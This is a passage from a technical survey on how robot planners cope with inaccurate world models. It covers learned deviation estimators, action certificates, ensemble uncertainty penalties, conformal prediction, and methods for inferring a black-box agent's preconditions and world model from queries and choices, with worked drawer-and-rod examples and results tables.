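To collect training data, the robot makes plans, carries them out and records each state, action and result. A program then gives the same state and action to every available model and measures how far each prediction is from the recorded result. Each action the robot takes therefore provides a training example for every model, including those the planner did not use.

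An underestimated error can ruin a plan, while an overestimated one only makes the planner too cautious. LaGrassa and Kroemer therefore penalise underestimates three times as heavily:

$$L(d, \hat d) = 3\max(0, d - \hat d)^2 + \max(0, \hat d - d)^2$$

Suppose a model's prediction is exact four times in five and 10 centimetres off otherwise. An error estimate of 2 centimetres minimises ordinary squared error, while an estimate of 4.3 centimetres minimises this loss. With a tolerance of 3 centimetres, the heavier penalty makes the planner reject the action. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the planner would accept the action under either loss, although the prediction is 10 centimetres off in one attempt out of five.

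LaGrassa and Kroemer tested the method on a robot arm that had to put a steel rod into a box or a partly closed drawer. The robot had a physics simulator and two sets of simple formulas. One set treats a rod near the gripper as rigidly attached to it. The other does the same for the edge of the drawer and ignores how the rods move. Both leave out that a rod held by its end swings in the gripper and often falls. The table gives the average distance between predicted and real states, followed by the estimator's average error in predicting that distance, both in centimetres.

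| Skill | Rod formulas | Drawer formulas | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a rod | 0.4 (0.2) | 0.4 (0.2) | 4.7 (0.7) |
| Lift and drop it | 8.3 (1.9) | 11.6 (7.6) | 11.0 (2.5) |
| Open the drawer | 16.0 (0.4) | 2.1 (0.6) | 7.0 (1.2) |

The simulator was the slowest model but not the most accurate on average for any skill. The estimator's largest error, 7.6 centimetres, exceeds the 5-centimetre tolerance for dropping a rod into the drawer. LaGrassa and Kroemer say that the estimator always predicted a large deviation in this case, which was enough to guide the planner.

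For each action, the planner uses the fastest model whose predicted deviation is within the tolerance. If no model qualifies, it leaves the action out of the search. On the drawer task, the planner found plans in 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 103 seconds using the simulator alone. On the box task, it took 0.4 seconds, compared with 31. Using the rod formulas alone took 0.2 seconds on the box task, but the resulting plans often failed on the real robot. The best-scoring plan often gripped the rod by its end, where the formulas were wrong. The estimator rejected such grips, which kept the planner from exploiting this error.

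The researchers trained the estimators on only 26 real runs of the box task and 17 of the drawer task, which they supplemented by swapping the two rods in the records and adding random noise. They proved that if the models agree wherever their preconditions hold, the planner's plan is at most a fixed factor worse than the best one, but they had no guarantee that the learned preconditions were correct.

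They also set the tolerances by hand, at 3 to 8 centimetres. An error smaller than that can still matter, because a gripper that closes one centimetre beside a drawer handle cannot open the drawer. LaGrassa and Kroemer acknowledge this problem and suggest a measure that reflects whether objects are in contact. A designer who already knows where accuracy matters can instead train the model to meet an error limit there, as Zhang, Paternain and Ribeiro (2021) did in *Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning* for a simulated drone landing close to the ground.

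### Choosing which attempts to make

Every training example for a deviation estimator costs a real attempt, and some attempts end with water on the floor. LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer (2024), in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models*, therefore had the robot choose its attempts. Their estimator outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the model's error, and the planner accepts an action if

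$$\mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a) < d_{\max}.$$

In use, $\beta$ is 2, so the planner accepts an action only if the mean error plus two standard deviations is within the tolerance. During training, $\beta$ rises from about −2 to about 2, so the robot may at first try any action for which the model might be accurate, and later only those for which it probably is. When several routes lead to the goal, the robot prefers steps with a low $\mu - c\sigma$, where the constant $c$ controls exploration. These are steps where the model is likely to be accurate but the estimator is still uncertain.

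LaGrassa and colleagues tested this on a real robot that had to pour 15 millilitres of water into a plant's container and spill no more than 5. The robot's model ignored the plant. After a few iterations, the model precondition for pouring covered a region above the container but below the leaves, where ignoring the plant does no harm. They report an improvement of about 80% after four real trajectories, but they tried only five planning problems at each stage, so each additional success raises the success rate by 20 percentage points.

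They also trained an estimator on random actions. In one scenario, it was good at identifying which steps the model predicted accurately, but the planner never found a route to the goal because the estimator's training data covered too little of the part of the environment the task required. High classification accuracy therefore doesn't show that an agent can plan with an estimator.

The estimator treats anything it can't observe as noise, which LaGrassa and colleagues say may make the precondition too restrictive. A hidden lock can make it either too restrictive or too permissive. Suppose a model always predicts that a drawer slides open by 30 centimetres, so it is off by 30 whenever the drawer is locked. With the 2022 loss function, an estimator would predict an error of 1.7 centimetres if trained in homes where 2% of the drawers are locked, and 22.5 centimetres if trained in an office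 where half are locked. With the 6-centimetre tolerance that LaGrassa and Kroemer used for opening a drawer, the planner would accept every drawer using the home-trained estimator and reject every drawer using the office-trained one. If it used the home-trained estimator in the office, it would accept every drawer and be wrong about half of them.

LaGrassa and colleagues suggest adding the hidden variable to the state where possible, or giving more weight to recent data. Recent data would help the moved robot only after it had pulled some locked drawers. The 2024 estimator also doesn't scale directly to states with many dimensions, so it would need changes before it could work with camera images or large latent states.

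### A certificate for the choice of action

A planner can choose the right action even when its predictions are inaccurate, as long as the errors don't change which action looks best. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, November 2026) presents CURE, a method that tests the choice directly. It was developed for video models that predict what will follow from an action. A utility function scores each predicted video, for example by how close a block ends up to its target.

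The certificate compares the planner $\pi$ with a fixed action $b$, taken in every scene $x$:

$$\mathrm{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat u_\pi(x) - \hat u(x,b)\big] - \hat\varepsilon\,\lVert \hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi \rVert$$

The first term is the utility advantage the model predicts for the planner. The second is a penalty that multiplies $\hat\varepsilon$, the model's estimated error in comparing actions, by a measure of how poorly the training data cover the comparison. Each weight $\hat\alpha$ is the probability of an action under the planner, or under the rule "always $b$", divided by its probability in the training data, so an action that is rare in the data has a large weight. Kim and colleagues certify a model if $\mathrm{Cert}_b$ is above $-\kappa$ for every action $b$, where $\kappa$ is a chosen tolerance.

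For example, suppose the training data contain only two actions, and the planner always chooses the rarer one, which has probability $p$. Compared with always taking the common action, the penalty is

$$\hat\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p}}.$$

If utility ranges from 0 to 1 and the estimated error is 0.05, the penalty is 0.12 when $p$ is 25%, 0.23 when it is 5%, and 0.71 when it is 0.5%. At 0.5%, even a large predicted advantage would hardly outweigh the penalty.

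Kim and colleagues used the same three percentages in their experiments for the share of training clips that departed from a default action. They measured regret, the utility lost by not choosing the best action, scaled so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. The certified shares below come from a simulated task of pushing blocks on a table, and the regrets are averages over four tasks.

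| Clips that depart from the default | Decisions certified | Regret, standard model | Regret, full CURE method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 25% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 0.5% | 4% | 0.69 | 0.39 |

In the block-pushing task, certified decisions had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the researchers instead selected the same share of decisions by how closely the predicted video matched the real video, the selected decisions had higher regret than the others, 0.49 compared with 0.26. The certificate also worked with CogVideoX-2B, a much larger pretrained video model, where certified decisions had a regret of 0.016 and the rest 0.245.

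The certificate is cautious, passing only 37% of decisions in the block-pushing task with the best-covered data, even though regret there was already near zero. Its rank correlation with regret was −0.67 across all decisions but −0.40 among the decisions of a single model, so some of its apparent skill comes from distinguishing well-trained models from poorly trained ones. The within-model correlation is still far stronger than that of picture quality, which was almost zero.

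When a model fails the certificate, CURE can collect new clips of actions missing from the data. In the least-covered version of the block task, 300 such clips reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while 300 extra clips from the original source reduced it only to 0.38. CURE can also retrain the model with more weight on rare actions, or average more rollouts. In the full comparison, CURE had a regret of 0.39. The closest competitor, which used disagreement among ten models to score actions cautiously, had 0.43.

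For a whole model, the certificate means that no single action, repeated in every scene, would beat the planner by more than the tolerance on average. A planner could pass and still do worse than one that adapted better to each scene. Kim and colleagues also have a version for individual scenes, which bounds the regret of one decision but checks only the actions that the data cover. Neither version certifies that the planned future state will come about. For example, if a drawer is jammed and every available action would fail, choosing any of them has no regret, even though the drawer stays shut.

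The theory also assumes that the planner chooses one action for the whole video, that the training clips are independent samples from one source, and that nothing hidden influenced both the recorded action and its outcome. The last assumption fails if the clips show office staff who know which drawers are locked. Suppose half the drawers are locked, all of them look the same on camera, and the staff pull the unlocked ones directly and fetch a key for the rest. Both actions are then common in the data, so the penalty for poor coverage is small. The model predicts that pulling directly always works, which matches validation clips of the same staff, so the estimated error is close to zero. Pulling without a key can therefore be certified even though it fails for half the drawers.

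Running the alternative actions would expose this mistake. Doing so is easy in a simulator but impossible with recorded video, so Kim and colleagues had to use a separate learned model to score those actions for the real-robot videos. Their results on real video therefore depend partly on that model's accuracy.

### When the planner searches for plans that pass

A planner can exploit errors in a test just as it exploits errors in a model. Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 targets, of which 80 are false, and a test rejects 95% of the false targets and accepts 95% of the real ones. The test then accepts 874 real targets and 4 false ones, so about one accepted target in 220 is false. If the false targets look like shortcuts, the planner will still choose one of those four.

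A learned test works best when it is trained on the proposals it will have to evaluate. Zhao and colleagues train the evaluator on the generator's current outputs while the agent learns. LaGrassa and Kroemer train on plans that their planner chose and the robot carried out, so the data include errors that the planner exploited. Neither method covers every plan that a longer search or a new task might produce.

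A fallible test can still be worth adding. LaGrassa and colleagues point out that a model precondition needs to cover only enough states and actions for the planner to find a route. Rejecting an accurate prediction therefore usually does less harm than accepting a false one. They also cite earlier work in which learning where a model fails took less data than learning a better model. For example, a robot can learn to avoid gripping a rod by its end without learning how the rod would swing.

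This advantage disappears when the cause of failure is hidden and its frequency changes, as when the robot moves from the homes to the office. The change would show up only in a record of the robot's predictions and their outcomes, so even an estimator that reports its own uncertainty could not detect it from what is visible.

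## Uncertainty estimates and what they miss

Many planners guard against bad predictions by estimating the model's uncertainty about each prediction as a single number and avoiding actions for which that number is high. Model deviation estimators learn such a number from recorded errors. The methods in this section mostly compute it from the model itself, so they need no extra attempts in the environment. Because one number covers all the validity conditions together, nobody has to list them, but they also can't be identified from the number.

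### Ensembles and penalties

Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, such as a handle that sometimes slips. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Developers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble of networks on slightly different samples of the same data. The networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful but extrapolate differently where data are scarce, so their disagreement serves as the estimate.

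*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a planner built on five such networks. To score a plan, PETS makes many copies of the current state, moves each copy forward with one of the networks and averages the rewards. On a simulated running task, it needed an eighth as much data to match a leading method that uses no model. PETS has no explicit penalty for disagreement, so if one network in five predicts that a drawer will jam, the plan loses only about a fifth of its expected reward.

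*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which limits how far the model runs by training a policy on short rollouts that branch off from recorded real states. The paper proves a bound on the gap between predicted and real reward, in which the model's error counts in proportion to the rollout's length. Taken literally, the first version of the bound implied that the best length was zero, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues could justify short rollouts only after measuring how well the model generalised to new policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the result to an economic model that is valid only locally. In MBPO the developer sets the length in advance, whereas *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the rollouts to the model's uncertainty.

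MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a robot earns one point for each centimetre that a drawer opens, and five networks predict the result of pulling it by the handle or by one corner. In the table, $u$ is the standard deviation of the five predictions.

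| Action | Five predictions (cm) | Mean | $u$ | Score, $\lambda = 1$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the handle | 29, 30, 30, 30, 31 | 30 | 0.6 | 29.4 | 29.9 |
| Pull the corner | 22, 28, 34, 36, 40 | 32 | 6.3 | 25.7 | 30.7 |

Without a penalty, the planner would pull the corner. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1$, it pulls the handle, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ it pulls the corner again. A related method, MOReL, ends the rollout wherever the uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

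Yu and colleagues proved that a policy's penalised reward in the model never exceeds its real reward, provided that $u$ is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action. They had no way to ensure that this condition held. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the formula as a common method and describes $u$ as typically the disagreement within an ensemble. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any one network predicted, and acknowledged that this has no theoretical guarantee. MOPO still had a higher average score than MBPO on eleven of twelve standard sets of recordings from simulated walking and running bodies, though results often varied widely between runs.

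None of these estimates would show that half the drawers in the office are locked. Networks trained on enough drawers in the homes would all predict a chance very close to 98% that a drawer opens, in the office as well as in the homes. MOPO's version of $u$ has the same problem. For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, the networks would predict a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.98 \times 0.02} = 0.14$ in both places, while the true figure in the office is 0.5.

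### Rollouts that drift toward familiar states

A rollout can also hide uncertainty that the ensemble detected at the start. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) trained five Dreamer-type models on each of four simulated control tasks, each with an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state. For each model, the study ran 50-step rollouts from the ten starting states with the lowest ensemble disagreement and the ten with the highest. A decoder turned the predicted latent states into body positions, and running the same actions in the simulator gave the true positions.

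From the unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from the familiar ones, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. Part of the fall could be regression to the mean, since the unfamiliar starts were picked for their extreme disagreement. But that can't explain why the error also grew from the familiar starts while disagreement stayed low. Predictions from the familiar starts stayed accurate when the model received a real frame at every step, so the decoder was not the main source of the error.

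Berger and colleagues think that rollouts drift toward regions of the latent space that the training data covered well. Each network in the ensemble predicts only the next step from the current latent state, so once a rollout reaches one of these regions, their predictions agree even if the real body is somewhere else. In the same way, a rollout that began with an odd-looking drawer could turn into a confident prediction about an ordinary one. The models also overestimated reward, probably because the trained policy did well in the well-covered regions.

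Berger and colleagues measured the mismatch between disagreement and error with both continuous and discrete latent codes. The proposed explanation is less certain because it rests on two-dimensional plots of the latent space that they call qualitative. They tested only the recurrent design that Dreamer uses, so the result may not carry over to joint-embedding models. In a model that predicts joint angles and velocities directly, they found instead that error and disagreement grew together. Chua, Janner and Yu developed their methods for this kind of model.

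### A penalty that came with more collisions

Even a good estimate of the model's error may be the wrong thing to penalise, because actions with unpredictable results can be safe and some dangerous actions are easy to predict. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot crossing a 10 by 10 metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot used lidar to measure distances along 32 beams. Its planner compared 50 candidate plans of ten steps each, scoring them by the distance left to the goal, the effort of moving, and a risk term with weight $\lambda$. Wang changed only the risk term, keeping the model and planner the same. The table gives the percentage of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

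| $\lambda$ | Model uncertainty | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

The model's uncertainty was high mostly in open areas, where it had little data. It was low near moving obstacles, because their motion was easy to predict once the lidar had detected them. Penalising uncertainty therefore pushed the robot out of open space and toward the obstacles. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was slightly negative.

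The rise from 26% to 34% could be chance, since it would be only about 1.8 standard errors if the two sets of episodes were independent, but the results do rule out much of a benefit from the penalty. The large improvements are easier to explain. With $\lambda = 0$, the planner's score took no account of obstacles, and the distance term added that information from the obstacle positions that the robot currently observed. The learned predictor's 14% is harder to interpret. Its listed inputs are only the robot's own position, velocity and action, and the obstacles were in new places in every episode, so it isn't clear how it could predict a collision.

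Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot observes only part of the state and failure has a sharp boundary, as a collision does. Uncertainty penalties work better in smooth tasks where the whole state is visible, which fits MOPO's good results. Wang also proposes that developers in any setting check how well an uncertainty estimate correlates with real failures in held-out records, and not use it as a penalty if the correlation is below 0.3. Model uncertainty would have failed this check before any collision occurred.

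### Carrying doubt along the rollout

LucidWM addresses the kind of failure that Berger and colleagues found by making each predicted step inherit the uncertainty of the steps before it. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, designed it for models with discrete latent codes, such as DreamerV3. In place of an ensemble, the network that predicts the next code outputs an amount of evidence for each possible value. If the total is $S$, the step's "doubt" is

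$$u = \frac{W}{W + S},$$

where $W$ is a constant, usually 2. If the model were a simple table, $S$ would be the number of times the agent had taken this action in this state. Eight times would give a doubt of 0.2, and never would give 1. By the same formula, the fixed 1% of uniform noise in DreamerV3's predictions amounts to assuming 198 past observations of every transition, even one that has never occurred. A neural network can only approximate the count, so Wen and colleagues added a training term that lowers the evidence wherever no recorded transition supports it.

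The trust in a step with doubt $u$ is $\tau = (1-u)/(1-0.01)$, so a step with the minimum doubt of 0.01 has a trust of 1. The trust in a whole rollout is the product of its steps' trusts. In one of the paper's examples, steps 3 and 4 of an eight-step rollout each have a doubt of 0.40 and the other steps have the minimum. The rollout's trust falls to 0.61 at step 3 and 0.37 at step 4, then stays there to the end, even though steps 5 to 8 look familiar. A per-step measure would return to normal at step 5. During training, lower trust shifts weight from the later predictions to the critic's estimate of future reward.

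Wen and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimate by opening a sealed room in a maze after training. On four kinds of world model, the estimate was higher for a frame from the new room than for a familiar frame 77% to 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Disagreement among three separately trained DreamerV3 models was higher for the new room only 21% of the time. The new room had the same walls as the rest of the maze, so the models usually disagreed less about it than about places the agent had visited.

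Multiplying the trust also helped, though less than it first appears. On one task, discarding the fifth of predicted steps with the lowest trust removed 32% of the error, compared with 19% using only each step's own doubt. But later steps are usually worse, and on three other tasks, discarding the latest steps worked as well as discarding those with the lowest trust. Among steps at the same depth, discarding those with the lowest trust removed 11% of the error on average over ten runs.

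In the most striking result, an agent reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362, but this comes from a single pair of runs. A larger test used *Crafter*, a survival game, where the agent chose among eight rollouts at every step. Over 50 runs, weighting the rewards by trust cut deaths by 7%, from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps.

LucidWM's trust is a product over the steps of a rollout, so it falls only if doubt rises above its minimum at some step. In *Biased Dreams*, rollouts from familiar states went wrong without any rise in disagreement. If LucidWM's doubt stayed at its minimum in such a rollout, trust would remain at 1 however large the error became.

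### Confidence in each part of a video

A video model can report a separate confidence for each part of the picture. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to estimate these confidences for a model that predicts video from a robot's actions. They compared predicted videos with real ones and marked each small part of the latent video as correct ($y = 1$) if its error was within a tolerance and wrong ($y = 0$) otherwise. In one version, the network outputs a confidence $q$ for each part and training minimises $(q - y)^2$. If a part is correct 70% of the time, the average loss is smallest at $q = 0.7$, so training pushes the confidence toward the true frequency. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches that frequency.

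The method then displays the confidence as a heat map over the frames. In one predicted video, a green object appeared from nowhere in the gripper as the robot reached for a pot. The map marked the object as doubtful, along with areas hidden behind the arm. Mei and colleagues recorded 50 further robot movements with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper coverings. They report that the confidence stayed calibrated on these, although their theoretical guarantee covers only situations like those in training.

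A model can be calibrated without distinguishing good predictions from bad ones. If 98% of the drawers in the homes open, a model that gives every drawer a 98% chance of opening is perfectly calibrated there but can't identify a single locked one. In the tests by Mei and colleagues, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for a version with one fixed tolerance and −0.17 for a version that accepts any tolerance. Both correlations have the right sign, but neither is strong. Still, a heat map shows a user where to look, which a single number for the whole video can't do.

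### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, uses a model's past errors to build a range with a guaranteed chance of containing the true value, even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. For example, a robot that predicts how far a drawer will open could use it to get a range that contains the true distance at least 90% of the time.

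1. Set aside some recorded pulls that the model has not trained on. Here there are $n = 19$.
2. Compute the error of each prediction and sort the errors. In centimetres, they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4 and 30. The last drawer was locked.
3. With an allowed failure rate of $\alpha = 10\%$, take the error at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$, which is 2.4 centimetres.
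4. Add and subtract it from each new prediction. If the model predicts 30 centimetres, the range is 27.6 to 32.4.

The guarantee holds because, if the new pull is no different in kind from the other nineteen, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the smallest eighteen, and in that case it is at most 2.4 centimetres.

Stricter guarantees require a wider range or more data. For 95%, the 19th smallest error sets the range. That error is 30 centimetres, so the range includes a drawer that doesn't open at all. For 99%, the robot would need the 20th smallest error, but it has only 19 pulls and would need at least 99. The guarantee is also an average over all drawers, so it can hold even though the 90% range covers most of the unlocked drawers and none of the locked ones.

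The counting argument holds only if the old and new pulls are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the twenty was equally likely. Suppose the range is right for exactly 90% of drawers in the homes, where 2% are locked, and that it is right for none of the locked ones. It is then right for about 92% of unlocked drawers. In the office, where half are locked, it would be right only 46% of the time, but the robot would still report it as a 90% range. Adaptive versions of the method can restore the average in the long run, but they widen the range only after the robot has missed.

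Planning can break exchangeability even if the robot never moves, because a planner tends to select plans that the model overrates. Errors on randomly chosen candidates are a poor guide to errors on those plans. As with model deviation estimators, the remedy is to use errors from plans that the robot carried out, but this works only until the planner or the model changes. In a ten-step rollout with a separate 90% guarantee for each step, every rollout could, in the worst case, include a miss. Scoring each recorded rollout by its largest error gives a single range with a guarantee that applies to all ten steps together.

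### From doubt to a condition

A warning can be useful without identifying the cause of a problem, but the right response often depends on the cause. In tests by Wen and colleagues, LucidWM's alarm went off before each of twenty falls by a simulated running robot. The median warning was four steps, which might be enough time to slow down. The alarm also went off in two altered mazes, one with a newly opened room and one with only some walls repainted. The agent's rule was to turn around in both cases. This saved time in the repainted maze because the painted area was a dead end, but if the goal had been there, the agent would have turned away from it.

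New paint can make a world model less reliable, as LeWorldModel's failures with a recoloured background showed. A high uncertainty estimate after repainting may therefore correctly indicate that the model's predictions are unreliable, even when every wall is where the agent expects it. The agent would have to know that the paint caused the high estimate before it could decide whether to trust its old route.

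A robot can't tell from a plan's probability of success, even a perfectly calibrated one, whether a condition is worth the time to check. Suppose a model correctly gives the four-mug plan a 67% chance of success. The only uncertain condition might be whether the drawer is unlocked, in which case the robot can find out whether the plan will work by tugging at the drawer. But the plan might instead depend on twenty independent conditions, each with a 98% chance of holding. Confirming that the drawer is unlocked would then raise the chance of success only from 67% to 68%.

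## Recovering conditions from an agent that does not state them

People often have to rely on an agent built by somebody else, without having seen its training data. They can still find out some of what its plans depend on. They can ask what would happen if it carried out a particular plan, or offer it two goals and watch which one it pursues. If they have access to its network, they can look for the plan there. If the agent is a language model, they can ask it for its assumptions.

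### Asking what a plan would do

In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) work out the preconditions and effects of a robot's actions by querying it. The user supplies a vocabulary of facts, such as "drawer unlocked", each with a definition that a program can check in a simulator. The robot supplies only the names of its actions. Each query consists of a starting state and a plan. The robot runs the plan in the simulator, and the answer is the number of steps it completed and the state it stopped in.

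The questions need to be chosen well because there are many possible models. An action can require a fact to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. The action can then make the fact true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Two of the nine combinations are redundant, which leaves seven for each pair of fact and action. Two actions and five facts therefore allow $7^{10}$ models, or about 280 million.

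The algorithm settles one detail at a time, such as whether "drawer unlocked" is a precondition of opening the drawer. It lists the three candidates for that detail and has a planner search for a plan whose outcome would differ between two of them. It then asks the robot for the plan's outcome and discards any candidate that the robot's answer contradicts. Discarding a candidate also removes every more detailed model built on it, so the algorithm never has to check each of the 280 million models.

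Suppose the drawer is closed and the robot's hand is empty. The program queries the outcome of the robot opening the drawer, once with the drawer unlocked and once with it locked.

| | Drawer unlocked | Drawer locked |
|---|---|---|
| If the drawer must be unlocked | opens | no step completed |
| If the drawer must be locked | no step completed | opens |
| If the lock doesn't matter | opens | opens |
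| Robot's answer | opens | no step completed |

The robot succeeds when the drawer is unlocked, which rules out "must be locked", and fails when it is locked, which rules out "doesn't matter". The failure alone would prove little, because the robot might have failed for a reason the program had not yet considered, such as a full hand. But the two starting states differ only in the lock, so the lock must be the reason. When a plan fails, the algorithm similarly finds a state in which the same action works and tests the facts that differ.

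Verma and colleagues prove that their algorithm always ends with models that behave exactly as the agent does. In tests on ten standard planning domains, it needed 17 questions for a domain with 3 actions and 5 facts, and 535 for one with 10 actions and 100 facts. It also recovered the correct models of two games whose simulators reported states as images, using 201 questions for *Sokoban* and 252 for *Doors*, but the researchers first had to write an image classifier for every fact. Another program, which learned from randomly generated runs, sometimes got close to the right model sooner, but its accuracy fluctuated, so a user could not tell when to stop.

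The proof assumes that preconditions and effects in the user's vocabulary can describe the agent completely. For example, if cutlery can jam a drawer but the vocabulary has no term for a jam, the agent may answer the same question differently at different times. The jam never occurs if the simulator doesn't include cutlery.

The answers also describe what the robot can do in the simulator, which may differ from what its own world model predicts. Verma and colleagues suggest that an agent with a reliable world model could answer from that model instead, which would make the answers the agent's assessment of itself. Those answers would be more useful for checking a planned future state. A program could start rollouts from chosen states, decode the last frame of each and compare the results. But to test the effect of a locked drawer, it would need a starting state that contains one, and a camera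 image can't supply that if the lock is out of view.

### Capabilities and updates

An agent's basic actions can be too fine-grained to be worth asking about. In a video game they are keystrokes, and a user learns little from the preconditions of pressing "left". Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, therefore look for larger units of behaviour. Their program observes the agent on random tasks, translates each state into the user's words, and records a candidate capability whenever the translated description changes. It then gives the agent sequences of states to pass through and infers from its successes and failures when each capability is available. In a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, for example, it inferred that the player can defeat the monster if the monster is alive and the player is next to it.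 Such a condition depends on the agent's planning as well as the rules of the game, so a better planner could change it.

Software updates can change an agent's conditions. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) gives the example of a planetary rover that used to collect rock samples whenever its battery was at least half full. After an update it needs a full battery, and mission planners who don't know this will send it on trips that fail.

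The program starts from the old list of preconditions and effects and a short recording of the updated agent. It uses the recording to identify entries that may have changed, and queries the agent only about those. New abilities are easy to detect because the agent does something that the old list rules out. Lost abilities are harder to detect because a recording of successes doesn't include what the agent can no longer do. To detect them, the program has the agent take the shortest route it can find to each goal. If the old list allows a shorter route than the one the agent took, the agent has probably lost an ability.

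When half the entries had changed, the program needed 61 questions on a rover domain to reach the accuracy that the original interrogation algorithm reached with 316. However, the program had only one recording of ten actions for each domain, and it treats an entry as possibly outdated only if something in the recording conflicts with it. If an update made a household robot unable to open drawers in the dark, but the lamp was on throughout the recording, the program would keep listing the old preconditions. When more than half of the entries had changed, accuracy stayed at 70% or above in five of the six domains, but Nayyar and colleagues did not recover the full model.

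### Watching which goal the agent picks

An agent's choices can reveal what it expects even if nobody asks it to predict anything. *Turns out general agents contain world models*, a blog post by kosti, illustrates this with bets on a ten-sided die. One bet pays $50 if the die shows 1, and the other pays a smaller sum if it shows anything else. Suppose a player who wants to win as much as possible switches to the second bet once it pays $10. The two bets must seem equally good to her at that point, so $50p = 10(1-p)$, and she believes the chance of a 1 is about 17%. The true chance is 10%, so her choices show that she overestimates it.

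*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that something similar works for any sufficiently capable agent. The agent receives a goal, which may have many steps and offer alternatives, and the observer sees only the actions it takes in response.

Suppose a robot has to pull a drawer 50 times, closing it between pulls, and can satisfy its goal in either of two ways. Before pulling, it can raise its left arm, in which case the drawer must open $k$ times or fewer, or its right arm, in which case the drawer must open more than $k$ times. The arm it raises shows which outcome it considers more likely. If each pull opens the drawer with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of openings follows a binomial distribution. The table gives the probabilities for $p = 0.2$.

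| $k$ | $k$ or fewer openings | More than $k$ openings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 69% | More than 8 |
| 9 | 44% | 56% | More than 9 |
| 10 | 58% | 42% | 10 or fewer |
| 11 | 71% | 29% | 11 or fewer |

The observer doesn't know $p$, so they infer it by raising $k$ until the robot changes arms, which here happens at $k = 10$. A robot that always chooses correctly would switch there only if $p$ were between about 0.19 and 0.21. Richens and colleagues estimate $p$ as $(k - \tfrac12)/50$, which gives 0.19.

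Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate $\delta$. For every goal of up to $n$ steps, the agent must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. The error in the recovered probability $\hat p$ is then at most

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

A goal of fifty pulls has 101 steps, two for each pull and one for raising the arm. With $p = 0.2$, the error is at most 0.06 if the agent's failure rate is 10%, and at most 0.08 if it is 50%. The method is less useful for rare events. If 2% of pulls fail and the agent's failure rate is 10%, the bound is also about 0.02, so the observer might conclude that pulls never fail. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that an imperfect agent need not have learned rare transitions at all. This is a serious gap for validity conditions, because the conditions people forget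 to mention are usually the ones that seldom fail.

The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, there are finitely many states, the probabilities never change, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. The last assumption fails for a household robot that can break a mug, because the robot cannot return to a state in which the mug is intact.

None of this works for an agent that is good only at goals it can reach with its next action. Such an agent has to know which action is best, but it doesn't need to know how good that action is. If pushing and pulling were equally likely to open the drawer, either would be the right choice whether the chance was 1% or 99%. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no limits on the probabilities.

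An experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents were trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, and with goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the method can work even when that assumption fails. However, these agents planned with an explicit learned model. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it does not test the proof's claim that agents without an explicit model contain one too.

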